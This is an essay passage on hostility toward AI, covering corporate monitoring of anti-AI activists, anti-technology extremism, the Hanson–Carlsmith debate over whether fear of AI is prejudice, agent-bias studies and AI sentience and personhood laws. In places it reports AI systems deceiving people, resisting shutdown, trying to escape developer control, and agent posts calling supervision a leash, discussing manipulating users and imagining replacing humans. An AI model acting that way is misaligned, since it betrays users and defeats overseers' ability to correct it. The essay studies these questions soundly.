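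Private companies conduct surveillance too. The American Prospect concluded that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. Some of the evidence comes from the company itself, whose advertisement for the intelligence specialist lists activism alongside terrorism and crime as a global threat to investigate. Its security staff, who already track protests near executives, said in a podcast interview that they want to become "predictive and preventative". Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions, but it had told *The Wall Street Journal*, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process".

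By its own account, Anthropic follows protests and keeps track of individuals. In its statement to the *Journal*, however, the company refers to behaviour and does not say that criticising AI is enough to make someone a person of interest. "Pre-crime" is the magazine's description. The evidence supports the claim that Anthropic monitors activism as a security matter, but does not establish that it keeps files on people for their opinions. Still, an advertisement that groups activism with terrorism gives activists reason to ask whether it does.

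The case of a user who told Claude that he had Amodei "in his sights" shows how such monitoring can go wrong. Anthropic reported him but would not give the police his messages, so they had to rely on the company's account of how serious he was. He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and he was never charged. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has some sympathy for the company because it could face heavy liability if it stayed silent and a killing followed. In Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, he adds that as AI companies become more hated, they face more pressure to report people who should never have been reported.

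### How to watch for violence

The case for some monitoring is strong. Attackers have already shot at a councillor's house and cut off electricity to tens of thousands of homes. In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano (2026) sees these and other incidents in Europe and North America as signs that anti-technology extremism is becoming an established cause of terrorism. Lubrano's other 2026 article mentions a man whom Italian police detained in Rome for allegedly planning attacks inspired by Kaczynski. The man also allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers. Rita Katz, who founded the monitoring firm SITE, told WIRED that she had seen "a notable spike" in online calls to sabotage data centres (The New American's *Feds Targeting "Anti-Tech Extremism" as AI Backlash Spreads*). She argues that even trolling can be informative when it comes from communities linked to real violence.

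But SITE also flagged a video about how a Meta data centre in Georgia had affected its neighbours. The video did not call for violence. Mistakes like this are hard to avoid when attackers are so rare. Suppose a million people criticise data centres online and ten of them are prepared to attack one. A screening method that caught all ten and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would still produce about 10,000 false alarms, or a thousand for every real attacker. Screening for complaints about electricity bills would be far less accurate.

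Lubrano wants better protection for executives, researchers and infrastructure, and wants the authorities to break up violent networks. He also says that people who worry about jobs, the environment or extinction should be heard, and that groups calling for regulation should not be treated as extremists. He argues that if the authorities present all hostility to technology as a security threat, they confirm what the most radical people have been saying. Abrams likewise wants intelligence agencies to concentrate on signs that someone intends violence. Neither tests whether surveillance has radicalised any critic of AI, so this part of the argument is based on general experience with extremism.

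A more immediate reason for restraint is that members of a protest group are often the first to notice when one of them becomes dangerous. Stop AI, for example, warned the police and the AI companies about its own former associate. Members have less reason to give such warnings if they expect the police to open a file on everyone else in the group.

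## Whether fear of AI is a prejudice

Some American police analysts treat fear of AI as a possible sign of extremism. The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of it is prejudice. He made his case in 2023, after about ten thousand people had signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI research. At the time, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was calling for a worldwide shutdown because he expected superhuman AI to kill everyone. If Hanson is right, the psychology behind persecution also influences people who have never insulted a robot and can give detailed reasons for their fear.

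### Hanson's argument

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson describes the reaction to AI as "othering", or marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination because it seems dangerously different. He mainly criticises the fear that AI systems will turn on humanity. He takes some other fears seriously. For example, he thinks AI might suddenly take most jobs, and recommends insurance against it.

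Hanson also recorded more than a dozen conversations with people who disagreed about this danger. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), he concludes that the best single explanation for their disagreement is that some of them "other" AIs more than the rest do. He compares this to favouring one's own race, gender or nation.

Hanson's *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* offers an evolutionary explanation for fear of AI. People are warier of creatures that differ more from themselves, which often made sense when the creatures were rivals. But natural selection also favours those who help their descendants, however different the descendants become. Few of our ancestors could do anything for descendants beyond their great-grandchildren, so people never evolved a general fondness for distant ones. Hanson regards AIs as "mind children" who will inherit humour, love, law and much else from us, and he thinks our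 wariness of strangers is misplaced when we apply it to them.

His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People distrust others more the more different those others seem, and they side with similar people against them.
2. Future humans will also be very different from us. They will have other values and greater abilities, and will displace earlier generations from power, possibly by force.
3. AI systems are no more likely than future humans to kill people, seize their property or create a worthless world.
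4. Many people nevertheless fear future AI far more than they fear future humans.
5. Therefore, the extra fear is mostly partiality towards our own kind.

Hanson defends the second step in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. He argues that human cultures are very flexible and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our descendants would then be "unaligned", the term AI researchers use for systems whose goals differ from what people want.

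For the third step, Hanson relies on law and competition. Working adults could kill all the retired people and take their savings, but they don't. He thinks this is mainly because they fear punishment and because anyone who started such a revolution might become the next victim, rather than because they are kind. He expects similar incentives to restrain AIs, which companies will design to fit into jobs that humans do now.

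Hanson's evidence for the conclusion is that people who worry most about AI also tend to see AIs as selfish, deceptive, alike and good at conspiring, and to place less value on any experiences they might have. He finds this pattern hard to explain without partiality. But anyone who believes that AIs will be deceptive and good at conspiring has a reason to fear them, whether or not they are prejudiced. The low value placed on AIs' experiences would be better evidence of prejudice, because a creature can be dangerous and still suffer. However, Hanson did not measure any of these opinions, and in the Corion experiments, perceived threat and concern for AIs rose together.

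### Carlsmith's reply

In his 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes seriously the accusation that fear of AI is a prejudice. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of what human minds can.) He agrees that people who worry about AI fear something that is different from them and that they cannot control, but he denies that this is always a vice. If a man named Bob differs from his neighbours in wanting to murder them, they are right to fear him and to try to stop him. They object to what Bob wants, and would object just as much if he looked and talked exactly like them.

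Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky and others who share his fears are generally willing to care about AIs that can feel, and do not mind that AIs are made of silicon. Racism and similar prejudices usually involve overlooking something the victims share with everyone else, such as the ability to suffer. But everyone has to draw moral lines somewhere. People eat apples but not babies and own laptops but not slaves, and they need to point to real differences to justify these distinctions.

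His main disagreement with Hanson is over the third step. Training an AI to do a human job does not guarantee that it will have human values, and the law may not protect people once AIs hold most of the power. The police and the army deter people from robbing the retired, but they would be much less of a deterrent to AIs that controlled them.

If future humans really would have values that we would find horrifying even after careful thought, the second step also gives us a reason to worry about them, and perhaps to try to influence what they become, rather than a reason to worry less about AI. Hanson does not want this conclusion. He points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith thinks we should ask whether the Greeks would be glad. Aristotle defended slavery, but if a good argument could have changed his mind, abolition was an improvement by his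 own standards. Hanson cannot easily give this answer, because he thinks reason has had little to do with how values change.

Even so, Carlsmith thinks Hanson has identified "a real discomfort". People who want to make AI safe want to decide what other minds will value, and there are good reasons to be wary of anyone who wants that control. Training an existing AI system to have different values also looks more like brainwashing than choosing which kind of system to create. Hanson calls such methods slavery, lobotomy and mind control, which assumes that the AI system is somebody who can be enslaved.

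Carlsmith's reply shows that fear of AI need not be prejudice, but not that the fear is justified. His series opens with the argument that AIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary, but he calls the logic "very far from airtight". If AIs turned out to be no more dangerous than our great-grandchildren, Hanson's explanation for the extra fear would look much stronger.

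The argument has since moved on to whether strange motives are dangerous in themselves. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives, and that a superintelligent AI of this kind would leave a world of no value to humans. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be alien but thinks that disaster does not follow. He compares such AIs to image-recognition programs, which are reliable enough for many uses even though they can be fooled by doctored pictures that would not fool any human. Similarly, an AI that dependably refuses to deceive people or seize power could be safe even if it did not think like a person.

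But Carlsmith also thinks that an AI with alien motives will be harder to predict, and he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than humans. Hanson had already allowed that wariness of unfamiliar things can be sensible because they are harder to predict. The two therefore agree that difference can be evidence of danger, but disagree about how strong that evidence is.

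Hanson does not seem to have answered Carlsmith directly. In a later interview with The Trajectory, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made civilisations robust. This gives him another reason to doubt that a future without AI would be safe, but it does not show that AIs will treat people well.

### Allport's test

The psychologist Gordon Allport gave the best-known definition of prejudice in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954): "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". He was writing about ethnic prejudice, and he did not think all avoidance of a group was prejudiced. He described an anthropologist who worked in a Native American village but seldom let his children visit it. The man feared tuberculosis, which was widespread in the village and had killed several children in the household where he was staying.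 His behaviour looked like bigotry, but presumably he would have let his children visit once the danger had passed.

Whether the generalisation about AI is faulty depends on whether the danger is real. Hanson wrote in 2023 that nobody had seen AIs develop substantially hostile intentions. By late 2025, Carlsmith could point to tests in which AI systems had deceived people, resisted being shut down or tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control. He noted that they mostly did so for reasons a human could understand, such as finishing a task, rather than for any alien purpose. These tests show that the danger is not imaginary, but not that it extends to human extinction.

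Hanson cites a study in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. With about eight billion people alive, even the lower figure amounts to an expected 30 million deaths, so a person who accepted it could be worried about AI without being prejudiced.

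It is harder to tell whether the belief is inflexible. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why. At the end, the worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. If failing to move is a sign of prejudice, both groups showed that sign. But they may have been waiting for evidence about the rest of the century that nobody can provide yet.

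Carlsmith accuses some people who worry about AI of being biased in how they treat evidence. They took it as a bad sign when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened users in 2023, but they did not become less worried when few later chatbots behaved that way. Someone who learns only from bad behaviour can become more afraid but never less, which is close to what Allport meant by "inflexible".

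Allport's definition also covers hostility to an individual merely for belonging to a group. Yudkowsky's argument concerns future systems more capable than any human, so it does not justify fear of simpler systems such as spam filters. Hanson thinks worried people still generalise too much when they imagine AIs joining forces against humanity. Clever people could band together against everyone else, but they do not, because they have little in common besides being clever. AIs that work for rival companies may not unite either. Whether they would depends on how they work, which researchers can study.

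The men in Sacramento who knocked over a food delivery robot, saying they were protecting the world from AI, fit Allport's definition much better, if they meant it. Fear of AI can therefore be a considered judgement or a prejudice, depending on how the person reached it and what would change their mind.

Researchers could test Hanson's claim about partiality more directly by describing a future run by genetically altered humans to some participants and one run by AIs to others. Both groups would get the same information about the rulers' values, abilities and chance of turning violent. If participants still feared the AIs more, that would be good evidence of partiality. At present, Hanson has only replies from his Twitter followers. Most of them worried far more about AI than about future humans because they assumed that humans would share their values, but he thought they could not explain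 this assumption.

### When AI agents sort people into groups

We could assess the danger more easily if we knew how AI systems treat humans as a group. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted Tajfel's experiment for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to make decisions on their own. They told 64 agents that they were students at a school and had each divide points between two other students by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 7 split the points evenly. When only one recipient belonged to the agent's own group, lower-numbered columns favoured that group. The experimenters also varied how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained.

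| Cost to the other group of each point gained | Average column when the other group was AI agents | Average column when the other group was described as human |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When each extra point for one group meant one less for the other, the agents gave about 15 points to their own group and 9 to the other, a somewhat larger bias than Tajfel's schoolboys showed on a similar task. The bias disappeared when the experimenters told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. It returned only after the experimenters tampered with the agents' beliefs so that they no longer thought the other group was human.

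Untampered agents therefore favoured their own side against other machines but not against people. This offers limited reassurance, because the fair treatment depended on the agents recognising a human, and software that handles claims or job applications may not be able to do that reliably. But the students were imaginary and no real people took part, so no one lost anything when an agent was unfair.

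The choices are even weaker evidence of motives, since the agents may only be repeating what people have written about Tajfel's experiments. Wang and colleagues think the bias comes from human writing and that a learned rule about treating humans well normally suppresses it. Neither explanation requires the agents to feel loyal to other machines or to dislike people.

Agents also write about humans without an experimenter's prompting. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) analysed about 1.1 million posts and a similar number of comments by 103,408 agents on Moltbook, the AI-only social network. They searched the posts for sentences that generalised about humans and used a language model to classify them. Of 5,248 sentences that judged humans' competence, morality, friendliness or autonomy, about 73% were negative. Most of these negative sentences concerned competence,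 such as complaints that humans are slow, forget things or cannot check what agents do. Another 5,695 sentences mainly described humans, for instance as having bodies or cultures, and most were neutral.

A small number of posts were much more hostile. Some described human supervision as a leash, discussed how to manipulate an agent's user or imagined replacing humans altogether. A few called humans "meatbags". The researchers found 36 posts that used such labels and received comments, and 11 of them had a commenter who repeated the insult.

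These insults resemble the early steps in the theory of persecution, but they are rare. After the researchers filtered out advertising and posts about cryptocurrency, the sentences they considered came from fewer than 1.4% of all posts. They did not compare these sentences with what agents write about other agents, or with what people write about humanity, which is often unflattering. The agents also did not consistently reject newcomers to their forums, the way members of human online communities sometimes do.

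Moltbook's agents have human owners who can set their personality or choose their topics, so a rant about human "meatbags" may be the owner's joke. The agent may also be imitating the resentful robots of science fiction. Xu and colleagues did not try to establish what the agents wanted, and their evidence cannot show that reading such posts makes an agent behave worse. But an agent that hides its mistakes from a supervisor can do harm whether or not it resents anyone. People can therefore be right to fear such behaviour even if they wrongly attribute it to hatred.

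### Could an AI system suffer?

The case for treating attacks on machines as less serious than attacks on people has so far depended on machines feeling nothing. Most experts think this is true of existing systems but are much less sure about future ones. In 2024 Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public about AI with subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that AI. The median researcher thought there was a 1% chance that such AI would exist by the end of that year, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's answers were 5%, 30% and 60%.

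AI researchers are not necessarily experts on consciousness. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues, among them philosophers and neuroscientists, listed features that leading theories associate with consciousness and checked AI systems for them. They found that none of the systems was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was. Their method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this and thinks consciousness may depend on being alive.

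In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were sentient. Only 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported a ban on developing it. These answers do not measure hostility, because someone can support a ban out of fear or because they do not want to create beings that might suffer.

Asking AI systems whether they can suffer does not settle the question. A language model has learned from vast amounts of human writing about pain and joy, so it could describe suffering convincingly without feeling any. Developers can also train it to deny having feelings, so a denial is equally uninformative. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some versions of Claude the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. The company said it was highly uncertain whether the model's welfare matters, but took the precaution in case it does.

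### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have pre-emptively barred AI from being a legal person, meaning something that can hold its own rights and duties. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. AI was only one target of Idaho's law, which also covers animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. When it passed, campaigners elsewhere had been seeking legal rights for rivers and lakes.

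A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. Out of context, these bans resemble laws that governments have passed against minorities. In 1935, for example, Nazi Germany stripped Jews of citizenship and forbade them to marry non-Jewish Germans.

The Ohio bill's resemblance to the Nazi laws is mostly superficial. The Nazi laws took away rights that people had been using, and those people suffered from the loss. No AI system has lost a home or a spouse because of a personhood law. The Ohio bill also has the practical purpose of keeping owners and developers responsible for the harm their systems do. If a company could blame an AI "person" with no money of its own, victims might have nobody to sue, which would widen the accountability gap that Veilleux-Lepage describes.

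Legal personhood is also a poor guide to whether something can suffer. American law treats corporations as persons for many purposes, although a corporation has no feelings apart from those of the people in it. Animals have feelings but are generally not legal persons, and every state has laws against cruelty to them. A legislature could likewise forbid people to torment a sentient AI without giving it the right to own property.

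A statute declaring all AI systems non-sentient is harder to defend. The claim is probably true of existing systems, but the statute would also apply to systems nobody has built yet, and it would remain in force whatever scientists discovered about them. That makes it a better example of an inflexible generalisation than most of the fears Hanson criticises.

If some AI systems could suffer, the word "persecution" might apply to how people treat them. But people who hate machines or kick delivery robots would probably not cause the worst harm. The systems most likely to have feelings might be the ones that companies run in millions of copies, and those companies could make them suffer through ordinary training and use, without any ill will. This would resemble factory farming more than a pogrom, and the theory of persecution would explain little of it.

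Sentience would not make an AI safe. People could still restrict a dangerous sentient system, as they quarantine patients who have done nothing wrong, but they would have to weigh its suffering against the danger and look for the least harmful way to control it. They would also have to judge each system separately, since two systems might write equally fluently even if only one had feelings.
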